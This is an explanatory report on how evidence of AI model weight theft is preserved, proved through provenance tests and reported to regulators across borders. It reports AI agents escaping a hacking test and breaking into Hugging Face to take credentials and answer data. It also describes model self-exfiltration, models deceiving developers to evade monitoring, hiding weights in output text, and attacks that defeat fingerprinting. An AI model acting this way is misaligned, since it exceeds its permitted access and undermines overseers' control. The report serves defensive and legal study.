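# Cross-border sharing of evidence about AI security incidents such as model weight theft

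## What is shared, between whom, and why it crosses borders

Cross-border sharing of evidence about AI security incidents means passing records, reports and warnings between companies and public authorities in different countries after an attack on or by an AI system. Developers worry most about the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. After such a theft, the developer, the rented servers and the suspect may each be in a different country, and the people whom the stolen model could harm may live anywhere. No single police force or regulator can then collect all the facts or warn everyone who needs to know. Most procedures for sending information abroad come from older fields (criminal law, company supervision and cybersecurity), and it is unclear how well they fit AI incidents.

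### Model weights and their theft

CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, describes weights as the billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent a model's knowledge. Toner (2026), who leads a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes as a file, which makes exfiltration (unauthorised copying out of the systems meant to hold them) difficult but possible. Size alone is probably a weak defence, since Toner also told the senators that hackers had just taken four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier of training data.

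An ordinary data breach harms the people the data describe, and the company can often limit the harm by cancelling cards or changing passwords. Stolen weights are a working product that a thief with enough suitable chips can run at once. As Toner pointed out, the thief does not need the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training the model.

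The developer also cannot recall the copy. Stolen access to a model is easier to detect and stop. In October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for other firms. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that Fireworks linked the attacks to "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's account with a model provider and resell the use of it. Victims can detect LLMjacking from their bills, which in some cases grew by more than $100,000 in a day, and can stop it by revoking the stolen credentials. A thief who runs stolen weights on his own machines adds nothing to the developer's bill and needs no credential that the developer could revoke. He could sell access to the model, or sell copies of the file to as many buyers as he found.

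He could also change the model. CBS News notes that Anthropic was able to ban and report accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, partly because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safety constraints and run it unobserved. This is already true of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, but the developer of a stolen closed model may have judged it too dangerous to release in that form.

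### Four events that people confuse

The simplest case is theft by outsiders, in which someone without permission gets into the systems of the developer or a supplier and copies the weights. When the attacker goes through a supplier, evidence of the intrusion may be spread across several companies. In the second Fireworks intrusion, the attacker got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, so an investigator would want logs from both companies.

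An insider already has access, so the dispute is about what he did with it and for whom. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer in California, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents about the company's AI chips and computing systems while building a business in China, as The Indian Express reported in *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Prosecutors did not say the documents included model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, a federal judge later upheld the theft conviction but acquitted him of espionage because the evidence did not prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Google's own records could show what he copied, but proof of any understanding with officials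 in Shanghai or Beijing would lie largely in China.

A more recent case, so far only alleged, also has a foreign side. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture talk about the company's technology (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). They later argued that he should stay in custody because he had considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). Neither report mentions model weights.

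Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. It is easily confused with what happened in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) says the agents took credentials and three partial datasets of solutions, which turned out to be for a different test. It does not mention any copying of the models' own weights, and no one has reported that the weights left OpenAI. Investigators can look for traces of an escape in the test environment and at the victim, but to establish self-exfiltration they would also need proof that a complete copy of the weights arrived somewhere else.

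In distillation, a company sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, without any break-in. Toner cited Anthropic's account of three Chinese firms that used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. She stressed that distillation lets a rival speed up or skip some stages of building its own model but cannot "steal" one wholesale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google treated it as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contract matter, although Toner allowed that recreating a competitor's training data this way might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. The distinction matters because foreign police will generally help only with a crime. Governments have nonetheless treated distillation as a security matter, and eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports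 a US warning about six China-based firms.

### Evidence, reports and warnings

"Sharing information about the incident" can mean several things, and a document that serves one purpose may be useless or harmful for another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to separate them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In its terms, incident reporting is a formal notification to an authority after a defined event, usually one way, from company to government. Information sharing is continuous, runs in many directions and depends on trust. Incident response means containing the damage. A weight theft would also require proof for a criminal court, which the Forum, writing about safety oversight, did not treat as a separate category.

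| | Evidence for a court | Report to a regulator | Warning to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads it | Prosecutors, judges, defence lawyers | The authority named in the law | Companies and agencies that the same attacker could hit |
| Content | Original logs, disk images and file hashes, with a record of who handled them | What happened, when, to which model, and what the company did about it | Signs of the attack and ways to block it |
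| Speed | Secure it at once; hand it over when the law allows | Notify by a deadline, then update | Send while the attack can still spread |
| Secrecy | Tight during the inquiry; the defence may see it at trial | Confidential to the authority | Low, once the sender has removed names and secrets |

The Hugging Face breach shows how much these needs differ even when they draw on the same material. The company's staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 log events, producing a timeline, the technical signs of the intrusion and a list of the credentials that the agents had touched. They used an open-weight model on their own machines, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists as one benefit that neither the attacker's data nor the credentials left the company. A prosecutor would want the logs complete and unaltered, while a regulator might need only the timeline.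 Other companies need little more than the signs of intrusion, and sending them the raw logs would have exposed live credentials to more people.

Speed conflicts with accuracy, most of all in reports. Fireworks first said that it had no evidence of access to customers' models. About a month later it announced that the attacker had reached incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts, as David (2026), a security engineer, recounts in *Fireworks AI Breach*. A regulator who had relied on the first statement would have recorded the incident as a theft of passwords. The Forum warns that deadlines produce premature and unreliable reports when they assume a company has already found the root cause. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest that where fast reporting would hinder containment, the law could ask for a brief notice first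 and the full account later. That seems the better design, provided that whoever passes the first notice to a foreign authority also passes on the corrections.

Mixing the purposes can itself discourage sharing. According to the Forum, companies will limit what they tell one another if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. The same is probably true of evidence, since a company's lawyers may hold back a frank early warning if they expect it to be used in court.

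### The parties and the three routes

The developer usually knows the most about the stolen model but also has the strongest reasons to say little, including trade secrets and legal liability. The cloud host holds records that the developer may never see. Both may bring in outside investigators. After the July incident, OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks, and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

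On the public side, police and prosecutors build criminal cases. Regulators enforce developers' legal duties; in the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. Cyber agencies such as CISA in the United States warn potential victims and help them defend their networks. AI security institutes, of which the British one is the best known, test what models can do, so they could advise on how dangerous a stolen model would be. Most of these bodies have counterparts abroad, but prosecutors deal with foreign prosecutors or justice ministries and regulators deal with foreign regulators, so information tends to travel through separate channels.

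There are three main routes:

- Under mutual legal assistance, one state formally asks another to obtain evidence for a criminal case.
- In an exchange between regulators, an authority that has received confidential information passes it to a foreign authority that has promised to protect it.
- With a redacted notice, a company or agency removes the sources, secrets and identities from a warning so that many recipients in many countries may read it.

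Arnold and Llerena argue that the United States and its close allies share an interest in exchanging selected information about AI incidents, and they point to a provision of the EU's AI Act that allows such exchanges under confidentiality agreements. They reason that the European AI Office will receive reports that could help protect people in the United States, and that sharing a report once it has been written adds little burden as long as it stays confidential.

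### What the public record holds

Few leaks of model weights are known, and most did not involve the case that worries developers, a break-in at their own company. For example, copies of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on public file-sharing networks in March 2023, when Meta was already giving the weights to approved researchers, and in January 2024 the French company Mistral acknowledged that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model.

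Fireworks comes closer, since criminals did break in, but it is less clear what they obtained. David writes that the attacker "reached" the weights, the company says the breach "impacted" incomplete models, and *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) lists unfinished weights among the leaked data. The models belonged to a small number of customers, and Fireworks mainly serves models whose weights are already public, so these may well have been customers' adaptations of open models. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Fireworks notified its customers and law enforcement, but does not mention any foreign authority.

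In the most telling episode, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging early in 2023 and took details of how the company develops its technology, but no weights. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board that year, mentioned the breach to the senators in one sentence, citing the New York Times article that had made it public, Cade Metz's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024). Metz reported that OpenAI's executives told staff and the board but not the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual without known ties to a foreign government. A company can hardly establish alone whether a hacker has such ties, but police with foreign partners might. Because OpenAI didn't tell any American authority about the breach, none could have passed the company's account abroad. The commentator thezvi wrote in *AI #192* that security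 testers had got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in third-party software, which suggests that internal messaging remains a weak point.

As of mid-November 2026, the public record contains no confirmed theft of the complete weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) and no known case in which evidence of a weight theft reached a foreign authority. The European Commission did receive reports of other AI incidents in 2026. It is hard to say how much the lack of public cases means, because the OpenAI breach stayed out of the press for more than a year, and a confidential report to a regulator or a sealed request to a foreign prosecutor would be no more visible to the public than that breach was at first.

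## Preserving the evidence and proving a model was stolen

There is no documented case to follow, so this example is hypothetical. A developer in California has a model with 1 trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so the weights take up 1 terabyte. A thief copies them to a rented server in the Netherlands and passes them to a company in a country that does not cooperate with foreign investigators. Later, someone offers paid access to a suspiciously similar model through an online interface in the UK.

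Records of the intrusion could prove that someone took the weights, but not that the model behind the British interface is the stolen one, since its operator might have built or licensed a similar model honestly. The developer also needs a provenance test, which examines whether one model derives from another.

### How long the copying takes

A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits, so transferring it would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Real transfers would take somewhat longer, because connections rarely run at full speed. A thief who deliberately kept to 10 megabits per second would need more than nine days, so the developer should save network records from the weeks before the suspected date as well as from the night of the alarm.

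A thief may also compress the weights before sending them, so the developer cannot count on finding a transfer of exactly one terabyte. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how compression makes theft more feasible. Halving the file size would halve both times above. The paper also recommends limits on outbound data and notes that the servers that answer users' questions do one predictable job. Unusual traffic from them should therefore stand out.

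A thief who controls such a server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's choice of words instead of sending a file. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a way to detect this attack. A defender can send the same prompt to a trusted server and compare the replies, but harmless numerical variation also produces differences. The method therefore combines weak evidence of theft from many replies. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, provided that normal traffic on the trusted server resembles normal traffic on the monitored one. To use the method after a suspected theft, a developer would need the old prompts and replies, which it may have deleted to protect its users' privacy.

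### What to secure first

Some evidence disappears as soon as staff start to contain the attack. Switching off a machine erases its working memory, and rebuilding it destroys the attacker's tools and leftover files. The developer should therefore copy the memory and take a disk image (a complete copy of the storage, including remnants of deleted files) before cleaning the machine, unless the thief is still copying data and only a shutdown would stop the theft.

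Cloud logs last longer, but they also expire. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, customers can by default see the past 90 days of activity in their account. A developer that learned of the theft only from the British interface might find the record of the break-in already gone, unless it had set up a longer-lasting log beforehand. It should also check whether its logs record when stored files are read, as well as changes to the account.

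| Item | What it can prove | When it may disappear | What it would reveal to a recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Which account opened the weight files, and when | After weeks or months, depending on settings | Staff names and internal systems |
| Cloud account logs | Who created machines, changed permissions or stopped the logging | After 90 days in the default AWS history | The layout of the developer's cloud and its defences |
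| Network records | How much data went to which address | Often after days or weeks | Addresses of customers and partners |
| Memory and disk images | The attacker's tools and commands | At shutdown (memory) or rebuilding (disk) | Passwords, source code, perhaps the weights |
| The Dutch server's disk and rental records | That the file arrived, and who paid for the server | When the customer wipes the server or the rental ends | Data about the host's other customers |
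| Hashes of the weight files | That a file found elsewhere is an exact copy | Only if the developer loses the original version | Almost nothing |
| Customers' queries to the model | Whether someone could have distilled it instead | When the developer's deletion date arrives | Users' private conversations |
| Secret test prompts | That a suspect model probably derives from this one | When the suspect learns them | The test itself |

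None of these pieces of evidence proves the theft on its own. The network records would show that about a terabyte went to a Dutch address, but not what it contained if the thief encrypted the transfer. The access logs would show an account reading the weight files in the same hours. The copy on the Dutch server would show that the weights ended up there. Only the hosting company can preserve that copy, so the developer should ask it to do so on the first day. Dutch privacy law or the company's own policy may prevent it from handing over the contents voluntarily, but it can still keep them while the authorities prepare a formal demand.

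*Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Grance, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), published by the US standards agency NIST, advises companies to consult their lawyers on local, national and international law before applying its methods. In an emergency, a quick call is enough before making the first copies, which stay inside the company.

### Hashes, time stamps and the chain of custody

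A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, so anyone can later recalculate the hash to check that the file hasn't changed. The developer should hash each log and disk image as soon as it is collected and have an outside service time-stamp the hashes, which proves that the files existed in that form by that date.

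Cloud providers can do part of this automatically. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, its logging service hashes and digitally signs log files so nobody can practically alter, delete or forge one without detection. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* adds that the feature is on by default for new logs and that the first signed summaries arrive in about an hour. The protection starts only when the service delivers a log file. An intruder with an administrator's credentials could have stopped the logging before then, leaving a gap in the log even if every delivered file is intact.

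The chain of custody records what each item is, who collected it, when and how, and every later handover. SWGDE's *Model Standard Operation Procedures for Computer Forensics*, from an American working group on digital evidence, tells examiners to work on duplicates and to avoid examining the original where possible. The developer can therefore lock away the originals and give investigators copies. Each recipient recalculates the hash on arrival and records the result. In the example theft, the record would also need every machine's clock setting and time zone, because the case depends on matching events to the minute and California and the Netherlands are usually nine hours apart.

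Engineers under pressure tend to skip chain-of-custody paperwork, which may not matter until a defence lawyer asks about it. *Digital forensics, from evidence handling to admissibility*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, points out that a company that has stopped an attack still has a legal problem if it cannot show who handled the evidence.

### Finding an exact copy

If the weights are still on the Dutch server, hashes are enough to identify them. The developer can send the Dutch police a 64-character hash of each file, and the police can search the disk for files with the same hashes. The developer doesn't have to send the weights, and anyone who intercepts the hashes can't reconstruct the weights from them.

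The method fails if the thief changes the files at all, because fine-tuning (further training on new data), compressing the weights or saving them in another format changes the hashes. The British operator would almost certainly have done at least one of these, and investigators would then have to compare the models themselves rather than their hashes.

### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them survive in the finished model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on this. A network's hidden units, which pass numbers from one layer to the next, could be reordered without changing what the model does, and ordinary training favours no particular order. If two teams trained their models separately, the units of one should match those of the other no better than after a random shuffle,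 whereas the units of a copy line up one for one. The test gives an exact p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this close if the two models had independent starts.

The test found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open models with the same design. It still worked on a model made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third as much data as the original training. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, the leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2.

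The last result shows that a match does not prove theft, because nobody stole Llama 2. Two companies that adapt the same open model will have related weights without any wrongdoing. A developer that trained its model from scratch and never published it does not face this difficulty. Fireworks' customers probably would if their stolen models were adaptations of open ones, since they would have to show that a suspect model contains their own later changes. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared over 110 pairs of open models by the overall size of the weights in each layer and by the main directions in which the weights vary. The directions helped them tell apart models with the same base but different further training, but this does not yet prove that one adaptation came from another.

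A thief can also defeat the exact test by rearranging the weights without affecting the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test that first matches corresponding units in the two models. It gave values near zero for every related pair they tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch, and it worked properly on 141 unrelated pairs. However, its result is not an exact probability, so an expert witness would have to defend it from experience. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) also tests its own signature on 55 pairs, including some with deliberately disguised weights.

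For all these comparisons someone needs access to both models. Sending the original weights to a foreign laboratory would create one more copy to steal, and export law may forbid it. It is usually safer for the foreign authority to send the suspect file to California, if its own law allows that. A third possibility follows from the size measure of Chen and colleagues, which reduces each weight matrix **W** to one number:

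t(**W**) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

Here the σ values, or singular values, describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A model with 100 layers and seven matrices in each would yield 700 numbers. The developer could send these to a foreign examiner, who could calculate the same numbers for the suspect model and check how closely the two sets correlate. In the researchers' tests, this measure perfectly separated models with a common base from models that only belonged to the same series. It has not been tested as legal proof, and a thief who expected it might find a way to distort the numbers.

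### Testing a model through its interface

The British operator may run only a website that forwards questions to servers in the non-cooperating country. Investigators could then send questions to the model but not inspect its weights, so they would need a black-box test.

Similar answers are weak evidence that one model was derived from another, because separately trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its own derivative (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*). A useful test therefore has to measure how much similarity would occur by coincidence. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives the original and the suspect the same random prompts and counts how often both choose the same next token. The test repeats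 the count between the suspect and unrelated control models, and identifies the suspect as a derivative only if it agrees with the original significantly more often than with any control. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the derivations the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, 1/250 the size of the model in the example.

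*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests for inherited mistakes. The test uses 40 multiple-choice questions, selected from 3,000, to which the original model consistently gives the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. An unrelated model rarely makes the same errors, so a suspect model that repeats them probably has the same origin. On 770 pairs of public models, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed ones, the test found 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the unrelated ones. The method of Nikolić and colleagues, which the same team applied to these pairs, found only 19.4% of the related ones at that false-alarm rate. Much of the drop came from a mismatch between plain prompts and chat formats, since the older methods did far better when both models received plain prompts. Published error rates evidently depend heavily on the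 setting, so a court should ask for figures from models and interfaces like those in the case.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is good enough for finding leads. If investigators screened 1,000 interfaces and one of them ran the stolen model, they would expect about ten false alarms and have roughly a one-in-eight chance of missing the real one. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement. The scores would be more useful in supporting a request to inspect the operator's weights, if the operator has any that investigators can reach.

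Kuditipudi and colleagues obtain much stronger results by using the order in which the model saw its training texts, which normally only the developer knows. Models remember recent texts slightly better than early ones. If the developer shuffled the texts at random, an unrelated model's familiarity with them could follow that order only by chance. For more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, the p-value was at most 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. In several of those six, the fine-tuning had badly damaged the model. The method needs many queries, totalling up to 5 million tokens for some models, which an operator might notice.

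The examiner would also need the training texts in the order they were used, and few developers would give that secret to a foreign authority. The researchers suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. This seems well suited to cross-border cases, because the articles are public and a competitor would learn very little from their order.

### A worked example with 20 secret prompts

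A developer can also prepare for theft by training its model to give particular answers to a few secret prompts. In *DNF* (2026), a study of one such scheme, the unaltered models gave all the planted answers, and 62–91% of the answers survived fine-tuning, depending on the model and the data. Ordinary prompts triggered a planted answer in 3 of 10,000 trials. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a scheme that spreads the owner's signature over many natural-looking answers, and reports complete success on three models, even after every modification tested. Both sets of results come from the designers' own tests.

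Suppose the Californian developer planted 20 prompts, and an unrelated model would give the planted answer to any one of them with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the matches are independent of one another, the probability of five or more is

P = Σₖ₌₅²⁰ C(20, k) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 15,504 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 0.985 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹

or about 1.5 in 100 billion. The figure 15,504 is the number of ways to choose which five prompts match, and the cases with six or more matches add almost nothing. A threshold of five also leaves room for fine-tuning. If only 62% of the planted answers survived, the developer would still expect about 12 matches, and the stolen model would fall below five less than once in 1,000 tests.

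Other schemes require much weaker proof. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reconstructs an earlier method, Chain & Hash, which uses ten private questions with 256 possible answers each and declares a match after two hits. An unrelated model picking among those answers at random would reach two hits about once in 1,500 tests, so a match would be a weak basis for a criminal charge.

The tiny probability in the example depends heavily on its inputs. *DNF* cites false-positive rates of 3% for one older scheme and up to 10% for another. With a 3% chance of an accidental match on each prompt, five or more matches would occur in about one in 4,000 tests. With a 10% chance, they would occur in about one in 23. The developer should therefore measure the false-positive rate on many unrelated models before accusing anyone.

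Whether the matches are independent matters even more. If the prompts and answers had leaked into public training data, a model built without the stolen weights could match on all of them at once. If the chance of such a leak were 1 in 1,000, the probability of an innocent match could not be much below that, whatever the formula gives. The figure of 1.5 in 100 billion is also not the probability that the operator is innocent, because even a perfect match would not show whether he stole the weights or bought them in good faith.

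### Why distillation can also produce matches

A distilled model may pick up the original's habits and errors along with its skills. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) exploits this by adding faint statistical marks to a model's answers and detecting them in a second model fine-tuned on those answers. An operator whose model matches the original could therefore claim that he had only distilled it. The claim would be plausible because the US warning reported by eSecurity Planet describes large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

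The *Stemma* benchmark contains distilled models, but Zhang and colleagues group each one with the model whose weights it started from, not the model whose answers it learned from. Their 1% is therefore weak evidence of how often a student would match its teacher. The training-order test has a similar gap. A small p-value rules out the suspect being independent of the developer's training run, but a distilled model is not fully independent of that run either, and the experiments covered fine-tuned and averaged models, not distilled ones. Planted answers to strange prompts are probably harder to acquire by distillation, since a distiller would seldom happen to use those prompts.

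Weight comparison distinguishes theft from distillation much better. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because it starts from its own random weights. Related weights would therefore refute a claim of mere distillation, if the original was never public. Unrelated weights would not rule out theft, since a thief could run the stolen model in private and distil a new one from it. If the developer finds no traffic in its query logs on the scale of the campaigns Toner described, it can challenge the operator's explanation. The operator could reply that he bought the answers from someone else.

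### Why the prompts must stay secret

A test that finds no match is weak evidence that a model was not stolen, because anyone who knows the prompts can train the model to answer them differently or block them at the interface. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the source of their questions could weaken their test in this way, and they tried it only in cases where no one was attempting to evade it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that completely bypass ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful.

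A court or foreign authority cannot simply trust a test that is kept secret from it. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that some fingerprinting methods are open to false claims of ownership. A dishonest developer could, for example, prompt the suspect model first and then present its answers as the planted ones. To prevent this, the developer can hash the full list of prompts and expected answers, with some random text added to prevent guessing, and deposit the time-stamped hash with the authority before anyone tests the suspect model. Once the list is disclosed, the authority can check it against the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it.

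Running the test also reveals the prompts, since the operator can read every question sent to his interface. The developer should therefore use only ten of the 20 at first. On the same assumptions, the probability of three accidental matches among ten prompts would still be only about 1 in 8 million. A court's expert could then repeat the test with the other ten after the defence has seen the first set.

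## Telling a foreign regulator: legal duties and the 2026 incidents

The Californian developer in the example may face its first legal deadline while its engineers are still copying disks. That deadline would probably come from the EU's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a model on the EU market, wherever it keeps the weights.

### The duty in the European Union

The Act's reporting duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the companies behind the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. The experts who led its drafting wrote that they had assumed these rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, but warned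 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

A company that only hosts other firms' models is not their provider. If thieves stole a model's weights from such a host, the model's developer would have to report the theft, but might first have to learn of it from the host.

Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), requires providers to track and document serious incidents. They must also report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities "as appropriate". The article sets no deadline in days. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. Fines can reach 3%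 of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's own definition of a serious incident, in Article 3, does not mention stolen weights. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone is hard to fit into that list, unless the loss of the weights counts as serious harm to the developer's property.

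The Code of Practice explicitly covers weight theft. Companies join it voluntarily and can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A developer that has not signed is bound only by the Act, which requires reporting without "undue delay" and defines reportable incidents more narrowly, so the developer can more easily argue that it need not report a theft.

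### Five days for stolen weights

Under the Code, the time allowed for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

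The five-day reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that discovers in October that someone stole its weights in March has five days from the discovery to report the theft. A reasonable suspicion is enough to start the period, so the developer can't wait for a provenance test. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances" but doesn't explain what those are.

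The wording fits a theft by outsiders a little awkwardly. It applies when the "involvement" of a model led to a breach, which better describes an AI agent that attacks someone than a file that someone steals. The glossary removes most of the doubt by defining exfiltration as access to, or transfer of, a model's weights or associated assets from secure storage by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. This definition covers human thieves, including an intruder who opened the files but failed to copy them. The glossary does not define a "serious" breach, however, and companies may disagree with the AI Office about where that threshold lies.

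### What the report must contain

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), its fields follow the information that the Code requires. The first seven of the nine items belong in the initial report.

| | Required information | What the developer in the example might write |
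|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start and end dates, or estimates | The hours in which the transfer ran |
| 2 | The harm and who suffered it | Loss of the weights; no known injuries |
| 3 | The chain of events | Entry to the network, reading of the weight files, transfer to the Dutch server |
| 4 | The model involved | Name and version |
| 5 | A description of the material that shows the model's involvement | A list of the logs, disk images and hashes it holds |
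| 6 | What the company has done or will do | Closed the intruder's access; asked the Dutch host to preserve the server |
| 7 | What it recommends that the authorities do | Look out for services that may be running the stolen model |
| 8 | The root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs | How the intruder got in; no outputs, if the model was only copied |
| 9 | Connected patterns from monitoring, such as near misses | Earlier failed attempts to reach the same storage |

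The fifth item matters most to anyone who hopes to use these reports as evidence. The company has to describe its material but not attach it, so the AI Office would learn that a disk image exists without receiving the image. A prosecutor who managed to see the report would know what to ask for, but would still have to obtain it separately. The company may also redact details where other EU law requires it.

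If the company does not yet know something, it records the gap and files the report anyway. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that the template lacks the clear field one would expect for showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without that field, someone who receives a copy later, perhaps in another country, could mistake the initial five-day report for the final one.

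Suppose the developer realises on 10 March that its weights have been stolen. Its first report is due by 15 March, and if it files on that day, it must send updates by 12 April and 10 May. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July. It must keep its records for at least five years, far longer than AWS keeps history by default.

The Code allows a company to call a weight theft "resolved" while the thief still has the copy, because the company only has to rectify the harm "if possible" and take measures against the remaining risks. The scheduled updates could therefore end before the British interface in the example opened. The developer would then have to decide whether its model's reappearance was a new incident, and reporting it as one would be safer.

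The Code also provides that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm act legal compares this with the EU's rules on personal data breaches, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. If the thief also took users' conversations, those data rules would generally give the developer 72 hours to file a separate report with a data protection authority.

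### Weaker duties in the United States

In the United States, California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena note that the three laws define the term identically, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. Theft of weights and loss of control over a model each count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third category covers harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

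The remaining category requires no victim, but it covers only models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A model that secretly copied out its own weights might meet this description, but theft by a person could not.

| | EU (Code of Practice) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
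|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Is weight theft reportable? | Yes, if the breach is serious | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Usual deadline | Five days for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days | 72 hours |
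| Shorter deadline | Two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | None |
| In force | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

A Californian company whose model was stolen could therefore have to tell EU regulators within five days but have no duty to tell California's. The Californian duty would begin if someone later used the stolen model to injure people, perhaps months after a warning could have helped. Arnold and Llerena argue that companies should have to report model theft even when no harm has followed. This would be a modest change, since by their account the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

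They also tested the fourth category against the Hugging Face break-in and found that OpenAI might not have had to report it. The agents arguably used deception, and the test arguably was not designed to provoke it, since it measured hacking skill under controlled conditions. But the break-in caused little financial damage and no injuries, so a materially increased risk of catastrophe would be hard to show. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot judge these questions until someone has investigated, although the purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

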